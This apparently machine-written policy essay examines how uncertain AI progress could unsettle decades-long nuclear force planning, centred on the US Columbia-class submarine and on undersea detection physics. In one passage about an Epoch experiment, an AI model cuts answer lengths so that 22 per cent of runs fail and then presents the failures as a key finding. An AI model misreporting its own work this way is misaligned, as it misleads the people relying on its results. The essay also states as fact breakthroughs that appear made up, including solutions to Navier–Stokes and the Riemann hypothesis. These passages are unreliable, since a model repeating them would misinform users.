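# How uncertainty about AI could disrupt long-term defence planning, budgeting and arms control between major powers

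## How major powers plan for nuclear stability decades ahead

Major powers decide decades ahead which nuclear weapons they will need to deter rivals from attacking. Missiles, submarines and bombers take ten years or more to develop and then serve for several decades. Each decision to build them therefore depends on a forecast about technology, above all about how well an opponent will be able to find and destroy them. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that forecast less certain. It may speed up the search for hidden weapons, or the science behind the search, or neither, and specialists disagree about which and how soon.

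The American Columbia-class submarine, which will carry long-range nuclear missiles, shows how much more slowly nuclear forces change than AI. Studies for it began in 2007, and the last of twelve boats should leave service in 2080, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). The boats have to stay hidden until then. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe told Congress that the Navy wants their weapon system to remain credible through 2084 (Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). Leading AI models are overtaken within months. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that the best models complete half the time. That length doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities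 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). If that pace held, the length would grow tenfold each year.

### What strategic stability means

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first or feels pressed to do so. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a similar definition in 1990 (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Specialists usually distinguish between crisis stability, the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, the absence of pressure to build more or different weapons in peacetime.

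The economist Thomas Schelling set out the mechanism behind crisis stability in 1958. In his analogy, which Pollack (2017) retells, a homeowner and a burglar meet with guns drawn. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But if shooting first carries an advantage, each has a reason to fire, and knowing that the other has the same reason gives each a further one. Two small temptations, neither enough on its own to cause an attack, can reinforce each other until one side shoots.

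Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues that crises and arms races are the same problem on different timescales, because in both, states are responding to the vulnerability of their nuclear forces. A state that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes. Within hours or days it can disperse them and raise their alert level, as the United States did at five bomber bases in August 1978 after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Over months it can move existing weapons, and over years it can build new ones.

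Not all governments use the term this narrowly. Acton notes that Russian officials extend it to imbalances in conventional forces, and that much Chinese writing includes balance and symmetry in the concept, which raises doubts about whether it can apply to China's relationship with a stronger United States. Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter rejected the concept outright in 1988, arguing that states seldom attack merely because they mistakenly expect to be attacked. Acton agrees that political disputes cause wars, but replies that once a dispute is severe, it matters a great deal whether either side feels forced to attack first. Force planning needs only this narrower claim, because planners can avoid weapons that reward attacking first even though they cannot know what disputes their country will face in 2060.

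### Why survival counts for more than size

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce attacks threaten this capability because they target an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Wohlstetter argued that matching the enemy's weapons one for one does not ensure the ability to retaliate, since a single old bomb might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground.

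Suppose a hypothetical state has *N* warheads and a share *p* of them would survive a first strike. The state needs *R* surviving warheads to threaten a retaliation that no attacker would accept, and this example sets *R* at 20. The state has a second-strike capability when *N* × *p* is at least *R*.

| Warheads before the attack | Share that survives | Warheads left | Enough to retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|
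| 100 | 30% | 30 | Yes |
| 400 | 4% | 16 | No |
| 100 | 15% | 15 | No |
| 134 | 15% | 20 | Yes |

The state with 400 warheads is less secure, and it has more reason to fire early in a crisis because it loses nearly everything by waiting. The lower two rows show the effect of better tracking by a rival. If the surviving share falls from 30 to 15 per cent, the smaller state drops below its threshold without losing a weapon. It can build 34 more warheads, which is an arms race, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. Launch on warning protects the missiles but makes a false alarm far more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false.

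The risk of losing most of the warheads also depends on how they are distributed, which the average doesn't show. If the 100 warheads are on 100 separate launchers, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that fewer than 20 survive is about 1 per cent. If they are on five submarines with 20 warheads each and the same odds per boat, the average is still 30, but the chance of losing all five is 17 per cent. Treating the submarines' chances as independent is also optimistic, because a method that finds one will probably find its sister ships. Real submarines are much harder to find than this example assumes, but the United States relies heavily on them, with about 70 per cent of its deployed warheads on submarines, according to Wolfe.

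A country cannot fully control how much of its nuclear arsenal would survive a first strike, because rivals work to reduce that share even when they have no plan to attack. Armed forces prepare to fight, so they seek more accurate weapons and better sensors, which also make a first strike more likely to succeed. Some strategists have welcomed this. Stewart (1967), in *Counterforce, Damage-Limiting, and Deterrence*, argued that deterrence depends on the enemy believing that one is able and willing to strike first. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* criticises the United States for pursuing stability and coercion together, although the two often conflict.

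### From two sides to three

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and three of them, the United States, Russia and China, dominate long-range planning. Kristensen and Korda (2026), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate in *World nuclear forces* that Russia had about 4,400 usable warheads in January 2026 and China about 620. SIPRI (2026) puts the American stockpile at about 3,700. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, writes of three nuclear "peers". China is not yet a peer in warheads, because it has about a seventh as many as Russia and keeps most of its own in storage away from their missiles. The term fits launchers better, since China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. China's arsenal is still growing.

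A third power makes the calculation harder. Suppose the United States wants 20 surviving warheads to deter Russia and another 20 to deter China at the same time. With a 30 per cent survival rate, it needs 134 warheads instead of the 67 needed to deter Russia alone, and Russia and China each face a force sized for two opponents. Measures against one state can also affect others. Pollack gives the example of American interceptors that, when fired at a North Korean missile, would fly towards Russian airspace in view of the radars that warn Russia of a nuclear attack.

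### Three commitments that rest on a forecast

States turn their expectations about technology into three kinds of long-range commitment. A force plan sets how many weapons of each kind a state will keep. The US Navy's shipbuilding plan covers the 30 years from 2025 to 2054 and keeps the missile-submarine fleet at about twelve boats for most of that time. A procurement programme produces the planned weapons and lasts longest. The programme for the Columbia-class missile submarine spans 73 years, from the first studies to the last retirement. A treaty typically runs for a decade or more. New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, was signed in 2010 and expired in February 2026.

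In the example, a force plan sets the number of warheads, and a procurement programme raises the share that would survive an attack by buying quieter submarines or harder silos. A treaty caps the rival's weapons, which limits how many targets the rival can attack. None of the three works as planned if the rival becomes much better at finding targets.

Force plans are easier to cut than to enlarge. When Congress asked the Navy and US Strategic Command to compare fleets of eight, ten and twelve submarines, they answered that a larger fleet can be cut if the threat recedes, but a smaller one is hard to expand if the threat grows. This gives planners who are unsure about AI a reason to buy more than their main forecast requires, and rivals will see the surplus.

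In procurement, the obstacle is that industry loses the ability to build older systems. Some writers proposed building more of the older Ohio-class submarines instead of designing a new class. According to the Congressional Research Service, a US admiral replied in 2013 that the Ohio production line no longer existed because industry had re-tooled it for attack submarines. Wolfe told Congress that the Navy had not delivered a complete aeroshell, the casing that protects a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere, since the 1980s, and that obsolete parts made it impractical to build more of the current missile. He was asking for money, which is a reason to discount his more dramatic warnings, but the production capacity is in fact missing.

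Weapons programmes also run longer than planned. The US Navy designed the Ohio class for 30 years of service and later extended that to 42. The United States originally planned to retire its Minuteman III missile in the mid-2030s but will now keep it until at least 2050 because its replacement is delayed, and Russia's new Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, according to Kristensen and Korda. The forecasts used to plan these weapons therefore have to hold for longer than the forecasters intended.

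Leaving a treaty is easy on paper, but information is lost afterwards and the treaty is hard to replace. New START's expiry ended the official declarations that told outsiders what the United States and Russia had deployed, and Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can be extended to three powers. Treaties also affect the design of weapons. In 2011 the head of the US Navy defended the choice of 16 missile tubes for each Columbia-class submarine partly by saying it was consistent with New START. The treaty has since expired, but the submarines will have 16 tubes until about 2080.

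Because of these delays, a state that discovers over a year or two that its forces have become easier to find cannot rebuild them in that time. It can quickly disperse them, raise their alert level or prepare to launch on warning, but these are the responses on Acton's scale that make a crisis more dangerous.

### Four uncertainties

The likelihood of such a discovery depends on several unknowns that public debate tends to conflate. One is what AI will be able to do, and even its present ability is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too high for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's own figures and found that the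 doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, while the task lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tests therefore establish the speed of progress better than the level of ability, but a naval planner can learn little about sonar from either. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, interviewed senior security officials and found none who felt able to predict the outcome. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, described decision-makers torn between "this will end the human race" and "this can't add 4 digit numbers".

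Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on military advantage depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, offers some historical support, recalling that Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted repeating rifles that already worked and kept their soldiers on muzzle-loaders. Destroying an enemy's mobile launchers would also be physically hard, because an attacker would have to track them all at once across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and hit every launcher before it moved. Perry World House concludes that slow absorption by armed forces matters more for reducing nuclear risk than the pace of AI itself. Slow absorption is reassuring for an agreement meant to last five years, but less so for a Columbia-class submarine,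 because an armed force that needed twenty years to absorb a new detection method would still have it by the middle of the submarine's service life.

Planners also do not know exactly what weapons their rivals have. After decades of observation, estimates of Russia's stockpile still differ by about 200 warheads, nearly a third of China's arsenal. US Strategic Command puts the total at about 4,600, and Kristensen and Korda put it at about 4,400. Software is harder to assess than missiles because satellite photographs can show a silo but not how well an algorithm detects a submarine against ocean noise.

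Beliefs about nuclear vulnerability can change a state's behaviour whether or not they are true. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack, which never came. In the example above, a state that believes its surviving share is 15 per cent will build the 34 extra warheads even if the true share is 30 per cent. It is at least as dangerous for a rival to overrate its ability to track the state's forces, because it may then think a first strike would work. Horowitz expects this kind of error early in a technology's life, when users trust it too much, followed by a period in which they trust it too little.

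Horowitz's main prediction is that the less confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the more willing it will be to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. He concedes that the evidence to test this does not yet exist, but he points to Russia, which sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional arms and has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. Senior American officials, by contrast, are more confident in their forces and have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into core nuclear functions.

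## The argument that AI could outrun weapons programmes

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written in November 2025 for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, argues that the United States can no longer rely solely on its programme of record, meaning the weapons programmes it has already approved and funded. The paper describes defence planning in terms of two clocks. The first marks how fast a country develops its weapons, and the second marks how fast science advances, and therefore what an adversary could bring against those weapons. Slow programmes were tolerable while the two clocks stayed in step. Generous, Cook and Pruet expect AI to speed up the second clock and leave the first almost unchanged, since even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

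A weapon can become useless in this way without wearing out. The German U-boat was lethal in its time but would not be today. According to the paper, intercontinental missiles would likewise make less sense if anyone built the missile shield that the United States sought in the 1980s.

The paper OpenAI published in February 2026 takes the argument further but does not independently confirm it. Its lead author, Jason Pruet, is a guest scientist at Los Alamos who also co-wrote the first paper, and the officials he and his colleagues interviewed include the laboratory's director and two deputy directors. Both institutions also have something to gain. OpenAI sells the technology whose importance its paper describes, and the Los Alamos paper recommends a large new computing facility for the weapons laboratories.

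### A century of research in ten years

Pruet and colleagues imagine that, by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years of work would then produce a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, so by 2040 the field would be where it would otherwise have been in 2130. The last Columbia-class submarine should retire in 2080. Before its first deployment, it would face sensing science 50 years ahead of what planners expected it to face at retirement.

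The tenfold figure is an illustration with no measurement behind it. The example also assumes that AI speeds up every part of the work, which is unlikely for a field that depends on ships and sea trials. Suppose instead that AI speeds up 70 per cent of the work tenfold, such as theory, instrument design and data analysis, and does nothing for the other 30 per cent. A project that used to take ten years now takes 3 years for the unchanged part and 0.7 for the rest. The total is 3.7 years, so the overall gain is about 2.7. In general, if AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*:

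overall gain = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. The table applies it to the submarine example, with a 2030 start and the same tenfold speed-up for whatever share of the work AI can help with.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | Overall gain | Years' worth of progress by 2040 | When science reaches the level expected for 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
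| 100% | 10 | 100 | 2035 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 53 | 2039 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 27 | 2048 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 18 | 2057 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 14 | 2066 |

The bottleneck affects the timing more than the power of the AI does. If AI did its 70 per cent of the work instantly, science would reach the level expected for 2080 in 2045, only about three years sooner than with a tenfold speed-up. Even with the bottleneck and a tenfold speed-up, the last submarine would still have about 32 years to serve when science reached the level expected at its retirement.

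Faster scientific progress also might not make submarines easier to detect. If a quiet submarine leaves no usable trace in the sea at long range, even a century of research will not find a trace to use. Faster science would also help the engineers who make submarines quieter, as well as those who search for them. The calculation shows how quickly the Navy's forecast could go out of date, but not whether the submarines would then be found.

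Evaluators have tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which gives a rough check on the size of the bottleneck. The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the assessment found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

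In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from the twofold figure to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be two to three times faster to double the overall pace of improvement. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas first, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

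In the formula above, a tenfold gain shrinks to twofold when AI speeds up about 56 per cent of the work. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so undersea sensing seems unlikely to gain more. With a twofold gain from 2030, undersea sensing would reach the level otherwise expected in 2080 by 2055.

Cotra, however, concludes that if better AI keeps speeding up the work on its successors, the gains will compound, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI is more cautious about its own laboratory, where it expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than the growth in code written and experiments run. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

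### How well the Los Alamos evidence holds up

Generous and colleagues argue that AI has already disrupted the second clock. They imagine an analyst in 2010 or 2015 forecasting scientific progress from its past rate, and give three examples in which the forecast would have been wrong by decades.

The best example is protein structure prediction, which means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape. In a regular blind competition, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016, or 0.8 percentage points a year. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold reached an accuracy that, at that rate, would have taken until the 2070s. Even an analyst who had doubled the historical rate to be safe would have predicted the 2040s. The achievement is beyond serious dispute because laboratories had measured the same structures by experiment. But AlphaFold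 learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had measured and published over half a century. There is no comparable public archive of recordings of quiet submarines passing sensors, and navies guard the recordings they have.

The second example is FourCastNet, an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations. That is between 15 and 16 doublings, so at one doubling every 18 months, faster computers alone would not have achieved this speed-up until 2045. The arithmetic is right, but the figure measures how fast a finished model runs, which is little guide to the pace of discovery. FourCastNet learned from decades of past weather, which scientists had reconstructed using a conventional simulation. Weapons designers often need results for conditions that nobody has recorded. Speed-up claims in related fields also deserve suspicion. The physicists Nick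 McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed research on AI for fluid simulation in 2024, and found that 79 per cent of the papers claiming to beat a standard method had compared AI with a weak version of that method.

Materials are the weakest example. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers predicted nearly 400,000 new stable compounds. At the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year, finding that many would have taken 160 years. But the researchers had only calculated that the compounds should be stable, and they reported that other laboratories had independently made just 736 of them, about 0.2 per cent. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported that it had made about 40 new compounds in 17 days, but Josh Leeman and other chemists re-examined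 the data and concluded that it had discovered none.

Generous and colleagues also cite a Microsoft prediction of 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials within 25 years. The OpenAI paper, however, quotes Microsoft's chief executive describing the same figures as a "goal".

The protein case alone shows that a forecast based on past rates can be off by half a century. But the examples don't establish that AI will have the same effect in fields with little data and slow experiments, which include much of military science. Generous and colleagues concede that they know of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but reply that a rival would keep one secret. That is true, but it means that the absence of a known breakthrough can never count against their argument, so planners need some other way to test it.

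### Cheap attempts and expensive checks

The Los Alamos paper's most original argument is that AI could make attempts at discovery so cheap that it becomes worthwhile to test huge numbers of unlikely ideas, which Generous and colleagues call "scientific strip-mining". They estimate that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 a thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents. Suppose instead that six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, look for a new way to break codes and in a good year produce one promising idea. That idea costs about $1.4 million. Each of the AI's ideas could be more than four million times less likely to succeed, and the AI would still cost less per success.

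They also expect AI to be better at combining ideas from different fields, because a model trained on the literature of every field does not depend on researchers knowing one another. They cite research by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans on important materials innovations, which found that discovery slowed by more than 50 per cent on average when the researchers who knew the necessary concepts were several acquaintances apart. In some cases the delay exceeded a decade.

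The cost argument applies only where it is cheap to check whether an attempt has worked. Generous and colleagues give three military examples: breaking codes, designing shaped charges (explosives that focus their force) and identifying undersea vehicles. In codebreaking, a computer can check a proposed factorisation at once. A shaped charge needs a good simulation and eventually a test firing. The argument fits submarine detection least well, although this is the example that matters most for nuclear stability. A new detection method has to be tested at sea on a real submarine, with enough trials to show that it doesn't also pick up whales and fishing boats. An attacker would also need to know that it works against the rival's submarines, which the rival hides.

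Events in 2026 have confirmed the argument in areas where results are easy to check. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, found with the company's AI. Computers have checked both proofs step by step. In 2025 Generous and colleagues wrote that no theory could tell them what 100,000 agents might discover on a supercomputer. The Navier–Stokes solution took about a tenth as many agents, and people had been trying to solve that problem for generations.

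Tests of AI models show a similar divide between work that is easy to check and work that isn't. The task length that METR tracks, counted in human working time, was about an hour in March 2025, when Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

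METR's update also covered work that needs judgement. Its staff asked models to design new tests of AI and considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also reports that newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks within a year, so the weakness may not last.

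Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs could not return one. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the important results. A sonar researcher who made the same errors could mistake the effects of a badly adjusted sensor for a discovery.

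These weaknesses may not last, so defence plans for 2048 cannot assume that AI will still have the research judgement of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* withdrew a prediction for the end of 2026 in February of that year, after Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. It then predicted that agents would succeed more than half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and METR's 27-hour result is consistent with that.

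### Between a discovery and a fielded weapon

Unlike a mathematical proof, which is complete when a computer has checked it, a method of finding submarines is of little military use until a navy has built the sensors, tested them on its own boats, spread them across an ocean and linked them to weapons that can arrive before the target has moved. Generous and colleagues leave this stage out of their two clocks. A rival still has to turn scientific advances into weapons through a programme with its own budgets and delays. Such delays are not only American, and Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. If a rival needs fifteen years to build a detection network, the defender has up to fifteen years to notice it and respond.

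The delay can be much shorter when the advance is software for equipment that armed forces already own. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of the *Economist*, gives the example of small attack drones in Ukraine. An average pilot hits the target perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the time, partly because of jamming. With AI guidance over the last few hundred metres, the rate rises above 80 per cent after about 30 minutes of training. Better analysis of signals from existing undersea sensors could spread in a similar way, though without a war to test it in. A discovery that needs no new hardware would therefore worry planners most, because it would leave them the least time to respond and would not be visible in satellite photographs.

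In the same interview Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says that AI might bring new ways to detect submarines, better batteries and materials that are harder to see on radar, but that it is difficult to predict which will come when. He also worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while China puts them to military use faster.

Some critics doubt that AI will speed up science. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Pruet and colleagues quote, argue that AI could even slow it down. If AI extracts good predictions from a wrong theory, researchers have less reason to replace the theory, and the field may stop advancing even as its predictions improve. Sceptics also point out that science as a whole has become less productive as the number of papers has grown. Others expect AI to speed up science by connecting separate fields, continuously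 rechecking old results and automating much of the cycle of hypothesis and experiment. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but admit that very few measurements exist.

Kapoor and Narayanan's objection is weaker for military planning than for science. To find submarines, a navy needs accurate predictions but not a correct theory of the ocean. The objection is stronger for a wholly new detection method, which might depend on physics that nobody yet understands.

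In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) asks how war would change if someone developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. He thinks the gains would be real but easy to exaggerate. Opponents adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and netting against drones. An AGI could identify a general's best gamble, but the gamble could still fail. Germany's invasion of France in 1940 succeeded, but a quicker French and British response could have cut off the advancing army. Opponents would also target advanced equipment, so the rate of resupply would limit what even a superior intelligence could achieve.

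Weisiger argues that no rational leader would attempt a disarming strike when nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, missiles are easier to launch than to stop, and a single successful attack would do intolerable damage. The two-clocks argument puts the first condition in doubt. The third would hold even if detection improved a great deal, because an attacker who found eleven of twelve submarines would still face the twelfth. That makes a deliberate surprise attack unlikely, but it does less to reassure a government that fears for its remaining submarine during a crisis, or to stop it from building more weapons beforehand. Weisiger expects military AI to be politically destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it, and the OpenAI and Los Alamos papers are written for their advisers.

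### What the two papers recommend

Generous and colleagues want the United States to run its own large-scale search for AI-enabled threats, because its scientists' discoveries are no longer a reliable guide to what rivals might find. They propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a facility where many AI agents would look for new military technologies and for weaknesses in existing ones. They also want closer partnerships with AI companies, and a separate organisation within the weapons laboratories to try out new ways of working. To support this, they guess that rivals' AI agents already produce and assess tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week, or soon will. They give no evidence for that number, which is implausible for any technology that has to be tested outside a computer.

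They doubt that modifying existing weapons would protect against weaknesses that AI finds. Their most far-reaching proposal is therefore to prepare a broad range of other ways to retaliate, including some that the United States has already developed but chosen not to deploy.

Having several types of weapon helps most against a single unlucky discovery, and much less against the general acceleration of science that AI might bring. If a rival has a 20 per cent chance of finding a way to defeat each type during its service life, a country with one type has a 20 per cent chance of losing its ability to retaliate. With three types that fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But if AI makes rivals better at finding weaknesses of every kind, the individual chances rise together. At 50 per cent each, the chance of losing all three is 12.5 per cent.

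The paper acknowledges that this policy could invite a destabilising arms race. A rival cannot easily tell whether a new weapon is meant for retaliation or a first strike, and may respond to either by building more weapons of its own. Keeping the new weapons secret would avoid provoking the rival, but weapons the rival does not know about cannot deter it.

Pruet and colleagues recommend research rather than new weapons, and they want AI companies to help governments find out how fast AI is changing science that matters for defence. Their main warning is that when scientists can't say whether AI will disrupt existing defences, expensive preparations look premature and governments do nothing. The resulting calm may be what they call "false stability", in which governments keep their old plans because nobody has shown them to be wrong, while the assumptions behind those plans may already be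 failing. They add that much of the dispute over when far more capable AI will arrive has narrowed to whether it will take two years or ten, and that both are short compared with the time security institutions take to change.

The warning is a persuasive reason to do research, which costs little compared with a fleet of submarines and threatens nobody if the fear proves wrong. It is a weaker reason to build new weapons, because an arms race started by mistake would do lasting harm. Governments could also begin with narrower tests than either paper proposes. A navy knows where its own submarines were during past exercises, so it could give each new generation of AI models the old sensor recordings and count how many of the submarines they find. A sharp rise in that number would be a signpost, an event chosen in advance as evidence that a planning assumption is failing. It would be far more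 directly relevant to the Columbia class than a time horizon for software.

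## The Columbia-class submarine and advances in undersea detection

The US Navy is buying twelve Columbia-class missile submarines to replace its fourteen ageing Ohio-class boats. It bought the first in fiscal year 2021 and the second in 2024, and in July 2026 it awarded contracts for five more. The award also covered nine Virginia-class attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines (Ceder, 2026, *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*). Seven of the twelve Columbia-class boats are now under contract, so the Navy could change the design of only the last five without renegotiating a contract.

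The Navy's fiscal 2025 budget put the cost of buying all twelve submarines at $126.4 billion, including expected inflation. The Congressional Budget Office expects $123 billion in 2024 prices, 16 per cent more than the Navy's estimate in the same prices. The first boat costs about $16.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, but $6.9 billion of that is mostly design work for the whole class. Naval News' *U.S. Navy goes All In on Submarines in Released Shipbuilding Plan* gives $62 billion for five boats between 2027 and 2031, or $12.4 billion each, though annual budgets can also include parts ordered early for later boats. The programme is close to the cost cap it needs special approval to exceed, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress.

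GAO estimates that the first boat will be delivered in March 2029, at least 18 months behind the contract, though the Navy still plans to have it ready for operations in October 2030. The newest report, *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026), gives a more hopeful outlook. It quotes Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the Navy's submarine programmes, as saying that the remaining work would have taken about four years at the pace of early 2026. The weekly pace has since risen to nearly 2.5 times that level, which would cut 48 months of work to about 19. GAO's warning still applies, because out-of-sequence work slows down as the hull fills with equipment and workers have less room to move.

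GAO expects the Columbia class to serve through 2084, and the Navy requires the boats to be stealthy enough to survive throughout that period. They are to carry about 70 per cent of the country's deployable warheads. According to *Columbia-Class Submarine*, by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), there was not yet enough data to judge the boat's survivability. The office expects the final assessment in fiscal 2029, about three years after the Navy ordered boats three to seven. Even that assessment can only test the boat against threats that people know how to model, so it cannot cover the sensors of 2070.

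### How submarines hide and how navies look for them

Seawater quickly absorbs radio waves and light, which hides a submerged boat from most of the sensors that find ships and aircraft. Sound travels much further in water, so navies have relied on it most to find submarines.

Passive sonar listens through underwater microphones, called hydrophones, for the hum of pumps and turbines, the beat of the propeller and the rush of water along the hull. Near the boat, sound spreads in all directions and its power falls with the square of the distance. The range at which a listener can hear the boat is therefore proportional to:

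√(sound power the boat gives off / weakest sound power the listener can detect)

If AI let a listener detect sounds a tenth as strong, the range would grow about 3.2 times and each hydrophone would cover ten times the area. The gain would be larger over long distances, where layers in the ocean can trap sound and make it fade more slowly. Picking a faint, regular pattern out of shipping noise, rain and whale calls is also the kind of task AI does well. But software can only use what the hydrophones record. If the boat's sound is far below the noise of the sea, the listener needs more hydrophones or more time. Listening four times as long only halves the strength of the weakest sound it can detect, and the boat keeps moving during that time.

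Active sonar sends out a pulse and waits for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. Because the sound travels both ways, the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, and doubling the range takes sixteen times as much power. The pulse also reveals the searcher, usually before the echo is strong enough for the searcher to detect the submarine. AI could help to distinguish a hull's echo from those of fish, rocks and the seabed, and to combine one loud transmitter with dozens of silent receivers.

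A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be eight times as sensitive to double its range. Aircraft generally have to pass within about a kilometre of the submarine to detect it. Better sensors, including quantum ones that AI might help to design, would also pick up natural variations in the field from waves, rocks and the upper atmosphere, which can mask the submarine's distortion. AI could subtract some of this background, especially if other instruments measured it at the same time.

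Radar satellites can look for the waves that a moving submarine raises at the surface, though they cannot see into the water. The main wake shrinks with depth by a factor of about e^(−*gd*/*v*²), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *d* is the boat's depth and *v* is its speed. For a boat 100 metres down at 20 knots (nautical miles per hour), the factor is about one ten-thousandth. At 5 knots it is so close to zero that no radar could measure the wake. A boat can also disturb the boundaries between warm and cold layers of water. These disturbances last longer, but similar ones occur naturally. AI could search far more images for them than human analysts can, but there would still be no images from the hours when no satellite was overhead.

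Aircraft can also probe the water with blue-green lasers. If light loses 3 per cent of its strength per metre of clear ocean water, about one part in 440 would survive the trip to a boat at 100 metres and back, and about one part in 200,000 for a boat at 200 metres. Light fades much faster in murky coastal water. AI could clean up the returning signal, but the boat can go deeper, and Gossrow gives the Columbia's published test depth as more than 244 metres.

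Underwater drones can carry these sensors to more places, and they have attracted most of the recent attention because navies could buy them in large numbers. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that a cheap drone is small and has little power, so it can detect a submarine only at short range, whatever kind of sensor it carries. Gliders that draw energy from differences in ocean temperature can stay out for very long periods, but they are too slow and weak to follow a submarine.

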